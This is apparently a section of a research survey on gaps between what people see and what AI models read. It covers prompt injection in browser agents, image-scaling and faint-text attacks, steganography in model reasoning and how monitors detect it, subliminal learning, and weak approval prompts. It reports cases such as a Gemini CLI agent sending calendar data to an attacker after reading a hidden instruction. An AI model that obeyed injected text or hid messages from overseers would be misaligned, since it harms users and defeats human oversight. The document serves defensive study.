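Browser agents are a particular concern because they read pages and act on them in the same session. Anthropic published early measurements of this risk in August 2025, when it introduced an extension that lets Claude operate Chrome. In 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new protections and 11.2% with them.

Those cases included all kinds of injection. A smaller test covered four types of browser-specific attack, including form fields that people cannot see and instructions in a web address or tab title. The protections reduced the attacks' success rate from 35.7% to 0%. Anthropic had designed the protections with such attacks in mind, so the result shows that it could block known attacks but is weaker evidence about new ones.

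In November 2025, Anthropic reported an attack success rate of about 1% for Claude Opus 4.5 in the same extension. The automated attacker could try repeatedly and combine known techniques. The company said this was still a meaningful risk, since an agent may visit many pages in a day. Gavish (2026) similarly writes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that prompt injection is not a problem that a company solves once.

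Anthropic's rates do not show whether the software removed the hidden text or the model received it but did not follow its instructions. If the model received it, the model and the person still read different content.

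## Images and screens that models and people read differently

When software gives a model a picture of a page instead of extracted text, the model doesn't read the text layer. But models process pictures differently from people, so a model and a person can still read different words in the same picture.

### How an image reaches a model

An image file stores the brightness and color of each pixel in a grid. Software usually shrinks a large image before the model receives it. The model's vision encoder then cuts the image into small square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. The model processes these lists, called visual tokens, alongside the tokens of the user's text. Claude, for example, uses patches 28 pixels square, so an image 560 pixels square becomes 20 × 20 = 400 patches.

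Shrinking an image can hide some details and reveal others. Take a photograph of a striped shirt with a faint stain, with brightness running from 0 (black) to 255 (white). On clean cloth, neighboring pixels alternate between 60 and 180. The stain darkens every pixel by 20, so there they alternate between 40 and 160. One common way to halve the width of an image is to replace each pair of neighbors with their average:

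- Clean cloth: (60 + 180) / 2 = 120
- Stained cloth: (40 + 160) / 2 = 100

At full size, the stripes differ in brightness by 120 and the stain changes it by only 20, so the stripes are much easier to see. In the smaller copy, the stripes disappear and only the stain is visible. People get a similar effect when they squint or step back.

Other resizing methods give different results. One that keeps only every second pixel would make the clean cloth either 60 or 180, depending on which pixel it starts with. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) reports that software libraries also implement the same resizing method differently. Two AI products can therefore give their models different small images from the same file.

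### Text that appears only after resizing

In August 2025, Trail of Bits demonstrated images that look harmless at full size but show readable instructions once an AI product shrinks them. The attack worked on Google's Gemini website and API, its command-line tool Gemini CLI, its developer platform Vertex AI Studio, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, another company's AI service.

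In the Gemini CLI demonstration, a user uploaded such an image, and the agent sent data from the user's calendar to an attacker's e-mail address without asking for confirmation. Gemini CLI showed no preview of the image. Vertex AI Studio showed a preview of the full-size original, so even a careful overseer would not have seen the version the model received.

The weakness was already known from older vision systems, many of which required every image to be the same size. Erwin Quiring and colleagues analyzed it in 2020. Attackers at that time usually aimed to make a system mistake one object or scene for another, according to Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents*. With a language model, the small image can instead contain a sentence that the model acts on.

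According to a news summary by AllMind, Google acknowledged the research but did not consider the problem a vulnerability in the default configuration, because a user would first have to switch off safeguards. Trail of Bits, however, says it used the default setup of Zapier, a service that connects Gemini CLI to other applications, and that this setup turns off confirmation. Both accounts can be true, since Zapier's default can override Google's. Google's reply also covers only actions taken without the user's approval, and even with confirmation on, the model would still read text that the user can't see.

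Zhao and colleagues measured how the effect changes with the amount of shrinking. They tested 300 images on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and a Qwen model. An image counted as a success if the model reported the hidden text in a smaller copy but not at 512 by 512 pixels. The average success rate was 58.8% at 64 by 64 pixels, 17.7% at 128, 6.9% at 224 and 5.6% at 336. Shrinking an image from 512 by 512 to 64 by 64 keeps one pixel in 64, which is far more shrinking than most documents undergo.

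Agents rarely acted on the hidden instructions. When a web page contained one of the images, Gemini 3 Flash reported the hidden instruction in 67.7% of runs but took a relevant action in only 4.0%, compared with 2.3% of baseline runs. GPT-4o reported the instruction in 30.3% of runs and took a relevant action in 3.7%, compared with 1.7% of baseline runs.

These results do not set an upper limit on how well the earlier attacks work, because Trail of Bits had matched its images to each product's resizing software. Zhao and colleagues also tested only whether models could read the hidden content at full size, not whether people could, so some of their images may not have hidden anything from a human viewer.

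Blurring or compressing the images before the model received them made almost no difference. Comparing the text in the full-size image with the text in nine smaller copies reduced the attack success rate from 61.4% to 24.3% without rejecting any of 70 ordinary images. Trail of Bits recommends a simpler solution, limiting the size of uploads and not shrinking them at all. If a product has to shrink an image, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the version the model receives.

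### Text too faint for a person

A model can also read text that a person does not notice, even when the text is on the screen at full size. Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity, has an assistant that answers questions about screenshots. Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported in October 2025 that the assistant obeyed instructions written in a color close to that of the background (Chaikin and Sahib, *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots*). The user only had to take a screenshot of the page and ask about it. Brave could not tell whether the model read the pixels itself or received the words from separate text-recognition software.

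Brave reported the problem to Perplexity on 1 October 2025 and published it on 21 October, with a timeline that lists no fix. The Decoder's *Perplexity's BrowseSafe tries to patch the gaping security holes* (2025) describes a detector that Perplexity introduced later. A detector that checks only a page's text would miss words that reach the assistant through a screenshot. Chaikin and Sahib recommend that browsers separate agents from ordinary browsing and let them open websites or read e-mail only when the user explicitly asks.

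People do overlook such text. *When Agents See Differently* (2026) tested this with a mobile app that had low-contrast text at the top of the screen. Of the 195 participants, 186 looked at screenshots and nine used the app on their own phones, and nobody noticed the text unprompted. Even after the researchers showed the screenshot group where the text was, 37.1% failed to find it, and roughly another 21.5% had to zoom in or brighten the screen first. Telling participants to "check the screen carefully" would therefore not have helped many of them.

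Models are not always better than people at detecting faint text. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models* (2025), people detected text embedded in a picture at an average strength of 1.73 on a scale up to 50, while DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny, a small open model, did not detect it even at 50. Whether the person or the model misses faint text depends on the model and on how the text is embedded.

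### Text that people read and models miss

In Liu and Ming's terms, faint or resized text violates soundness, because the model receives a claim that the person can't see. Text that only people can read violates completeness, which is a particular problem for content moderation, where companies use models to check far more images than people could review.

*When MLLMs Miss What Humans Read* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes "squint text", whose letters are formed by broad areas of light and dark in a picture full of fine detail. People can read the letters directly or by squinting. The researchers collected 1,076 such images, mostly profile photos, from a working moderation system. The images contained web addresses, contact details and slogans, but the reviewing model had reported "no text".

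Six people transcribed all the images, and the researchers then gave the same images to several models. The scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how closely a transcription matches the correct text, with partial credit for small errors.

| Reader | Original image | Shrunk to one-eighth of its width and height | Shrunk to 40 × 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | not tested | not tested |
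| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 38.2 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 24.4 | 34.4 | 66.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 22.4 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 27.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 8.1 | 6.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B after special training | 88.6 | 49.6 | 76.1 |

Larger or more capable models did not do better. Qwen3.5-9B scored slightly higher than the much larger Qwen3-VL-235B and about three times as high as GPT-6 Astra. Shrinking the images first as a defense helped the Qwen models and Gemini but not GPT-6 Astra, and Claude did worse at the smallest size.

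A simple classifier using only Qwen3.5-9B's internal data about an image could tell almost perfectly whether the image contained hidden text, but it was much less accurate at telling which character was there. Some trace of the text therefore reaches the model even when it answers that there is none. Fine detail seems to be the main obstacle. With the number of visual tokens held at 64, blurring that detail raised the score from 29.2 to 67.0, while changing only the contrast helped much less.

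Peng and colleagues then trained the model to read the originals. One copy of Qwen3.5-9B, the teacher, received the original image, a shrunken version and the correct text. A second copy, the student, received only the original and learned to match the teacher's predictions. The student's score rose from 26.5 to 88.6. Training on the correct transcriptions alone raised the score to only 72.5, and the model's score on questions about ordinary documents fell from 95.9 to 64.7. With the teacher method, that second score fell only to 93.0.

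The weakness is therefore not permanent, but models need specific training to overcome it. The improvement carried over only partly to other collections of hidden text. On one, the score rose from 1.8 to 44.6. The researchers chose the 1,076 images because they contained squint text, so the scores do not measure how much harmful text moderation systems miss overall.

### Two texts in the same place

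*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, September 2026) used a font that overlays two texts, one spelled in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. In the example that gave the paper its title, the outlines read "SORRY ROBOT" and the shading reads "HAPPY HUMAN". The font's designer meant it to let people write messages that AI systems misread.

The researchers made 300 images and showed each to two of ten participants. They also gave all the images to six models: GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5. A transcription counted as correct only if it matched the text exactly, ignoring capitalization and spacing.

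| Image size | Text | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 pixels | Outlines | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| 512 × 512 pixels | Shading | 96.3% | 0–1.0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Outlines | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Shading | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

At full size, people read both texts in 96% of the images, but the models read only the outlines. In the small images, the outlines disappeared and the models read the shading about as well as people did. The same model can therefore give two unrelated but correct transcriptions of one file, depending on how much the software shrinks it.

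Telling the models about the second text hardly helped. In half of the runs, the prompt explained that each image contained two texts and described how to read the shading. With this prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite returned an average of 1.99 texts per image, but the second was almost never right. Sometimes the models recognized a few letters and guessed the rest, but more often they produced an unrelated phrase. An overseer who knows about the second text and asks for it may therefore get a plausible but invented answer. The study used one font and only English text, although İncidelen and colleagues suggest that stamps and watermarks could cause similar problems in real documents.

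### Broken characters in Chinese and English

The problem occurs in more than one writing system. *Visible Yet Unreadable* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 four-character Chinese idioms, with parts of different characters joined together, and 100 eight-letter English words, with the two halves printed over each other in different colors. Ten people, each reading their native language, identified every item correctly.

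No model identified more than 5.2% of the idioms exactly. On the English words, the best result was about 20%, from GPT-5 with a prompt that explained the task. The models found some words much easier than others, recognizing "keyboard" 55.6% of the time across the tests but never "hardware", while people showed no such difference. Newer models have since replaced the ones in this study, but the squint-text results show a similar weakness in 2026.

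### What a picture of a document leaves unsolved

Having the model read the rendered page, a defense discussed later, removes the differences that come from a file's text layer, such as replaced text and misleading font tables. But the model then has to recognize the words in an image instead of receiving them as extracted text, which may be less accurate.

*VISTA-Bench* (2026) compared nine models' answers when given the same text as characters and as images, with print from 9 to 48 points. Most lost more accuracy with very small print and with a brush-style font. Even with ordinary fonts, several did noticeably worse with images than with characters, while a few did about as well. A page image of Li's equipment manual would include the pressure limit that some extractors drop from the footer, but a model might misread the small print.

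Formatting can also change how a model interprets words that it reads correctly. Ide, Yamada and colleagues (*Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, 2026) gave four small, older open models pictures of 100 short sentences that mixed praise and criticism. The models labeled each sentence positive, neutral or negative, scored as +1, 0 or −1. Printing the positive words in green or blue raised the average score of Qwen2-VL-7B by up to 0.42, and printing the negative words in red lowered it by up to 0.48. The scores of two LLaVA models barely changed. A person would also see the colors but would normally treat them as decoration.

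A preview of the exact image the model receives would solve the resizing problem, because the overseer could see any text that shrinking had revealed. But an overseer looking at the same pixels as the model could still overlook faint text that the model reads, or read shaded text that the model misses.

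## Messages hidden in text that looks ordinary

A person and a model can get different information from a file even when they receive the same characters. One way this happens is steganography, which hides the existence of a message inside content that looks ordinary. In text, the message can be encoded in choices that make no difference to most readers, such as writing "large" in one sentence and "big" in the next. A reader who knows what each choice stands for can recover the message without other readers noticing it.

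Software can delete invisible characters, but it can't remove these messages the same way, because every character is visible and necessary to the text. An image of the page doesn't help either, because it shows the same words. In Liu and Ming's terms, the extracted text is sound and complete. The problem appears only when a model's answer or action depends on a message that the overseer cannot read.

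### The prisoners' problem

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) sets out the standard example, which dates from 1983. Two prisoners, usually called Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but the warden reads all their letters and will stop them at the first sign of a hidden message. They need letters that look innocent. Encryption alone would not help, because a page of scrambled text would itself make the warden suspicious.

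Simmons showed that the prisoners could hide a message in the part of a letter that proves who wrote it. He later wrote in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that the hidden message uses up some of the bits that protect against forgery. If 20 bits protect a letter and the prisoners use 8 of them, 12 bits of protection remain, and the open message does not change.

With AI systems, the overseer is the warden. The prisoners could be two agents that exchange emails, or a single model that writes out its reasoning and uses it to reach an answer.

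### How much ten word choices can carry

Suppose a letter has ten places where Alice can independently choose among four equally likely synonyms. Each choice carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the letter can carry at most 10 × 2 = 20 bits. That allows 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different messages, enough for any six-digit number but not for a detailed escape plan. A short message can still matter, since a signal to approve or reject a payment needs only one bit.

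The limit is lower if some synonyms are more common than others. Suppose ordinary writers use one of the four words 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. If Alice uses all four equally often, the warden may notice that her letters contain unusually many rare words. If she keeps to the usual frequencies, each choice carries only about 1.4 bits, and ten choices carry about 14.

### When hiding counts as secure

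Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a paper first presented in 1998, turned the warden's suspicion into a number. A method of hiding is ε-secure if

D(P_C ‖ P_S) ≤ ε

- C is covertext, an ordinary message with nothing hidden in it, and P_C gives the probability of each possible covertext.
- S is stegotext, a message that contains hidden information, and P_S gives the probability of each possible stegotext.
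- D is the relative entropy, which measures how different the two sets of probabilities are. It is zero only if they are identical.
- ε (epsilon) is the largest difference allowed. If ε is zero, Cachin calls the method perfectly secure.

D is the sum of P_C(x) × log₂(P_C(x) / P_S(x)) over every possible text x. If Alice uses the four synonyms equally often, each choice contributes 0.7 × log₂(0.7/0.25) + 3 × 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.25), or about 0.64 bits. Ten choices contribute about 6.4 bits.

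The value of ε limits how reliably any warden can detect hidden messages. A warden who never accuses an innocent writer misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε). With ε = 0.1, the warden misses at least 93% of hidden messages. With ε = 6.4, the minimum is only about 1%, so the definition offers Alice almost no protection.

Cachin warns that the result depends on how accurately P_C describes real messages. An encrypted message can look exactly like a string of random bits, so it would be perfectly secure if prisoners normally sent each other random bits, but no warden would allow that. Nobody knows the exact probabilities for ordinary prose, so a proof of security applies to a model of the language and may not hold for the letters people actually write.

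### Rewording as a defense

An overseer can destroy a message hidden in word choices without finding it. If the overseer picks one of the four synonyms at random in each of the ten places in Alice's letter, the probability that all ten words stay the same is (1/4)¹⁰, about one in a million. Bob would be just as likely to get the whole message by guessing. Always using the most common synonym also destroys the message, because the choices then carry no information.

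In the twentieth century, postal censors reworded messages to disrupt any hidden ones they might contain. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, and the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?", which suggested that the original wording was a code.

Rewording works less well if the hidden message depends on something that rewording preserves, such as which facts the letter mentions. It can also introduce errors, because few synonyms are exact. In a contract, replacing "may" with "must" changes a permission into a duty. If rewording alters the meaning of one sentence in a hundred, a 200-sentence contract will contain two such errors on average, and the chance that it contains none is about 13%. If a person approves the original and an agent acts on a reworded copy with such an error, the two have read different content, which is the problem rewording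 was supposed to prevent.

Researchers also use rewording to test whether a model hides information in its written reasoning. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this. Another model rewords the reasoning, and Anthropic then trains one copy of a base model on the original version and another on the reworded version, and compares their performance. If the copy trained on the reworded version does worse, the original wording may have contained something useful that the rewording removed.

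Anthropic tried this in 2025 with math solutions from an early version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two copies were about equally accurate, which suggests that hidden reasoning played no significant role. Anwar and colleagues point out that neither result of such a test is conclusive. Accuracy may stay the same because a hidden message survived the rewording or because the base model failed to learn how to use it, and it may drop because the rewording removed legitimate steps.

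Rewording each step while the model is still working would be a more direct test, but the interruptions alone can reduce accuracy. In exploratory trials at Anthropic, asking the model to divide its reasoning into blocks, without any rewording, lowered its accuracy on a math test by 7%.

### How well models hide and recover messages

In the largest comparison so far, models could hide only very short messages. *NEST* (Karpov, 2026) gave 28 models an everyday question, a sequence of digits and a rule for hiding the digits in the answer. With four digits, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, hid the whole sequence correctly in 54% of trials. The paper's headline figure of 92% includes credit for partly correct sequences. Opus 4.5 did equally well with eight digits but never succeeded with sixteen. The best result with sixteen was 4%, from Grok Code Fast. The digits also formed regular series, such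 as the numbers from 1 to 8, which contain less information than arbitrary digits.

Models did even worse at hiding a calculation. In 83 trials with five models, none solved a secret math problem and hid its working in an answer to a different question. Karpov concludes that developers don't yet need to monitor agents for steganography but should keep testing for it. Average accuracy in the digit test rose from 43% for Claude Opus 4 to 55% for Opus 4.5, and newer models have since come out.

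A model may also fail to recover a hidden message. In *Beyond End-to-End Recovery*, Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) had three smaller models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash) write 7,200 texts with hidden messages. They used a program to check whether each message could be reconstructed, and separately asked a model to read it. In 168 cases, the program found the message but the model did not.

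The models differed greatly in their ability to decode the messages. Given the same 158 texts and the rule for decoding them, Gemini recovered 157 messages, GPT 19 and Claude one. Gemini had written 153 of the texts. Much of the difficulty was in finding the relevant features of the text. On another set of 72 texts, more detailed instructions raised Claude's score from 5 to 57.

Even a correct answer does not prove that a model read the message carefully. Tailor and colleagues changed one character of the hidden message in 58 texts that Gemini had decoded. Gemini returned the old message in 44 cases and the new one in only four. It may have been restoring a familiar word, as chatbots did with the missing word in the homework problem. A reader that replaces unexpected characters with likely ones is no use when the hidden message is an account number.

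Models sometimes hid messages in patterns that the instructions had not specified. The program could reconstruct the message from such patterns in 706 texts, 675 of which came from Gemini. The researchers found some of these patterns only by studying the texts afterwards, so an auditor who checks for one known pattern can miss a message that another model reads easily.

In these evaluations, the models were told to hide something and given the rule for doing so. The results show what models can do on request, but not whether a model would invent a code or use one without being asked.

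More elaborate methods have their own practical problems. *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 148 ways of hiding messages in text. Many newer ones have a language model write the whole text, which allows longer messages than changing a few words. But the receiver may need the same model and prompt, and small differences in computation or in how software splits the text into tokens can corrupt the message. The field still has no ready-to-use software.

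### Subliminal learning

Information can also pass between models when nobody has written a message. In July 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can acquire a trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait, which they called subliminal learning.

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the basic experiment. They told a model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, and asked it to continue sequences of random numbers. A filter removed anything that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers and asked it to name its favorite animal. A control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the special instruction.

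The students often adopted the teacher's preference. The effects were largest for politicians, a category that van der Weijden and colleagues added to the original design. The Qwen student whose teacher favored Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with about 0.06% for the control student. Some preferences did not pass on, and for three animals the Qwen student became less likely to name the teacher's favorite. The effect was weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral.

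Models can pass on skills in the same way. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a Qwen student that improved at counting letters after training on a better teacher's answers to general instructions. A control student stayed at the original model's 26.6% accuracy.

### Whether the models must share a starting point

Cloud and colleagues found that transfer through numbers largely required a teacher and student built on the same base model, and they gave a mathematical reason. Training adjusts a model's weights, the values that determine its behavior. If both models start with the same weights, then under certain conditions, training the student on the teacher's output moves the student's weights in a direction similar to the teacher's own change, even if the output is about something else.

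Later work shows that a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of small students on numbers. The table shows how many students gave the teacher's favorite animal a higher probability than any control student did, and the typical rise in that probability among those students.

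| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

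*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar contrast in larger models. After training on the same million number sequences from a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57 to 80% of its answers, depending on the training settings. A Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

The advantage of starting from the same model depends on how the student is trained. Tang and colleagues also trained students on the probabilities that the teacher assigned to each possible next token, which contain more information than the text alone. Preferences then passed between different models too, and pairs that started from the same model had no consistent advantage. Developers commonly use such probabilities to train smaller models from larger ones.

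### Why it is not deliberate messaging

Unlike Alice in the prisoners' problem, the teacher has no message, code or reader. It is told to love cats and asked for numbers, but nobody asks it to influence another model, and the student does not decode anything.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the trait passes on because the instruction shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, which affects both its choice of numbers and what it says about animals. A student that learns to imitate those numbers acquires a similar shift, and with it the preference. For some animals, such as raccoons and giraffes, the shift did not change the model's stated preference. Consistent with the explanation, training did not pass on a preference for those animals.

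Tang and colleagues provide further evidence against a coded message. They counted how often the biased teacher began an answer with each number, then built new sequences by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. This removed any message in the order of the numbers, but 40 to 92% of the effect remained in one family of small models, and 5 to 36% in another. Earlier studies of larger models found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. The order therefore seems to matter more in some models than in others, but an effect that survives random drawing does not require anyone to have written a message.

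### Detecting hidden information

Most statistical detectors compare a suspicious text with ordinary text. Yan and colleagues counted 148 hiding methods but only 60 detection methods, most of which have not yet been adapted to large language models. Anwar and colleagues see a deeper problem when the text is a model's reasoning. A researcher needs examples of reasoning with nothing hidden in them for comparison, but selecting those examples requires the detector the researcher is trying to build.

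Asking another model whether a text looks suspicious doesn't solve the problem, because well-hidden messages look normal and strange wording can be a harmless result of training. Anwar and colleagues show an odd passage from the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and say it is unclear whether the wording carries a hidden message or is a side effect of training.

Their alternative is to measure what a text enables its readers to do. They give the same reasoning to the model that wrote it, which they call the receiver, and to a comparable model that doesn't know any code, the sentinel. They then measure how much the text improves each model's performance on a task. The steganographic gap is

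Δ = I_rec − I_sen

where I_rec is the receiver's improvement and I_sen is the sentinel's. In one experiment, reasoning that contained code words raised the receiver's accuracy by 52 percentage points. A sentinel that knew some of the code words gained 37 points, so the gap was 15 points, or 29% of the receiver's gain. For a sentinel that knew none, the gap was 92% of the receiver's gain.

The method works only if an investigator can give the text to both models, test their responses safely and see an effect during the test, so it would miss a message that has no effect until a month later. The result also depends on the choice of sentinel and task, since a weak sentinel may do badly for reasons unrelated to a code. Anwar and colleagues had to create the hidden reasoning themselves, because current models have little ability to produce it.

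The researchers also used the measure to improve rewording. They trained a small model to reword the reasoning so that the sentinel could use it too and the receiver still gave the same answers. This nearly eliminated the gap, but it required access to a model that could already use the code.

An investigator with access to a model's internal activity can examine that instead of the text. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes tests of five base models trained to hide four-character messages. Measurements of internal activity clearly distinguished the altered models from the originals, but someone who has only the text cannot take these measurements. Ordinary capability tests would have given little warning, since the altered models' average scores fell by only 0.8 to 6.4%.

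Subliminal learning is difficult to detect in the training data. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate a biased teacher's numbers from control numbers, and it scored 0.53, where 0.50 is chance. A better classifier might detect more, but an overseer reading the numbers would find few signs of the bias. Rewording the data may not be enough either. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that a related effect survived rewording, and they recommend also auditing the trained model.

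### How worrying the evidence is

Researchers disagree about how much subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider it fragile. LoRA is a common, inexpensive form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest with a moderate number of added weights, and it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights.

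The effect also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left it empty. A company that changes the prompt after training might therefore remove much of the effect without knowing it was there.

Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small model after training all its weights, so LoRA cannot be the whole explanation. Their strongest results between different models often came after long training that also harmed the students' general language ability, damage that a developer would probably notice. Nief and colleagues used only 10,000 examples per student and tested a limited range of settings. The effect is real, but nobody can yet reliably predict when it will appear. Van der Weijden and colleagues consider it a concern for companies that train models on other models'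 output, and suggest finding out why Ministral hardly shows it.

Karpov's view that routine monitoring for deliberate messages can wait is reasonable for long plans and hidden calculations, given how badly the models did at them. It is less reassuring for short signals, because Opus 4.5 could hide eight digits about half the time without special training, and one bit is enough to tell another agent to approve a payment.

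## What the gap does to review, approval and audit

A person approves an agent's action based on what the screen shows. That approval authorizes the action only if what the screen showed, what the model read, and what the system carried out agree on every detail that matters to the decision.

### One invoice, three versions

Suppose an agent reads a supplier's invoice for $1,200 and asks an employee for permission to pay it. The supplier's account number ends in 18. The table shows one case in which everything matches and three in which something doesn't.

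| Case | Screen showed | Model read | System carried out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matches | $1,200 to account 18 | $1,200 to account 18 | $1,200 to account 18 |
| The invoice has a gap | $1,200 to account 18 | $1,200 to account 81 | $1,200 to account 81 |
| The payment changes after approval | $1,200 to account 18 | $1,200 to account 18 | $1,200 to account 81 |
| The extractor drops the footer | $1,200 to account 18, "already paid" | $1,200 to account 18 | $1,200 to account 18 |

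If the invoice has a gap, the employee may check the account number on the page and then approve the payment in a window that shows only "Pay this invoice?" The employee could notice the 81 if the window also showed the account number the agent was about to use.

When the extractor drops the footer, the agent makes exactly the payment the employee approved, so comparing the screen with the action finds nothing wrong. The employee wrongly assumed that the agent had read the whole invoice and would have mentioned an earlier payment. The test therefore has to include what the model read.

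Sometimes the detail that matters for an approval is in an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals. A note from a vendor contains injected instructions, and the agent copies individual invoice rows into a file. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name look right, but the approval window doesn't show where the file's contents came from.

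### Review by one person, use by another

Review often happens before anyone gives a file to a model. Li considers a file most dangerous when one person inspects it and another relies on the model's output. Someone who opens the budget spreadsheet and then asks an assistant for the total can notice that the two figures, $1,000 and 1,000,000, differ. If a manager inspects the spreadsheet and a colleague asks the assistant, each has only one figure. Companies often divide work this way to prevent fraud, but here it means that nobody compares the two figures.

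In résumé screening, the recruiter who opens a résumé may not be the person who set up the software that ranked it. The separation is wider when a company adds a document to a collection that its AI assistant searches, because the extracted text can then affect answers to employees who have never opened the document.

"Trojan Source" showed that code review has the same weakness, because the reviewer approves what the editor displays. Coding agents add another problem, because some of their actions leave no trace in the code they write. A developer can read every line of a new function without learning that the agent opened a file of passwords while writing it.

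*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among the developers who checked most or all of the agent's code with care, 61% frequently let some kind of action through without looking at it closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. The reason can't be determined from the survey, and the sample was not representative, but the results give no reason to think that knowing about the danger makes people check more.

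### Instructions that the user seldom sees

Agents also load text that tells them how to work. Some of it is in instruction files such as Skills, and Rehberger's altered Skill showed that a person can read such a file carefully and still not see everything in it. Some also comes with the tools an agent uses.

Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. Each tool has a name, an optional display title and a description of what it does. MCP's *Tools* page (July 2026 version) recommends that applications make clear which tools the model has and when it uses one, but does not ask them to show users the full descriptions. A user may therefore see a title of two or three words while the model receives a paragraph-long description.

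*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports a large user study that included a case in which an altered tool description led an AI travel agent to inflate a competitor's price and then recommend the attacker's preferred vendor. The user saw a well-argued comparison and had no reason to look at the description.

A description can also change after the user has approved the tool. MCP lets a server change its list of tools over time and provides a message to notify the agent's software. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most MCP applications do not ask the user again when a description changes, so the user has approved only the old version.

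Servers can also attach labels to their tools. *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) explains that these labels describe whether a tool only reads data, can destroy it, or reaches outside its local environment. They would be useful in a confirmation window, but they come from whoever runs the server, and the standard requires applications to treat them as untrusted unless the server is trusted. A window that calls an action "read-only" based only on the server's label is showing the user an unchecked claim.

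### What confirmation windows leave out

Some confirmation windows contain almost no information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a May 2026 survey, found that ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of the agent Manus asked "Allow this action?" without any context. Most prompts in products on the market showed a raw command on a single line.

Even when an approval prompt shows the complete and accurate command, the user may not be able to tell what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of incidents with agents, and 31 involved approval prompts that did not make clear what would happen. One example is a prompt to run a setup script. The command is short and looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

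Other approval windows show something false. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, several coding agents displayed a harmless file name when the edit would change a sensitive file. Amazon, Google and Cursor have since fixed this. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) describes a web page where a button labeled "Save draft" transfers $5,000. The user approves the action if the window repeats the label, which matches their request, but refuses if the window names the transfer, the recipient and the amount.

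An accurate approval window is not enough if the action can change after the person approves it. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) audited ten software frameworks for building agents. In four of the eight approval mechanisms where the audit could measure how firmly an approval was tied to an action, other software could change the action after approval. The audit covered the features as documented, and a careful developer could close several of these holes.

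The rules on what an approval window shows are mostly recommendations. MCP says that applications "should" ask for confirmation and show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server. In technical standards, "should" lets a developer do otherwise for a good reason, while "must" allows no exception. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) uses "must" for one-click installation of a local MCP server, a program that runs on the user's own computer. The application must display the exact command "without truncation", with all its arguments and a warning. Delimarsky concedes that an attacker may still write a command that looks legitimate.

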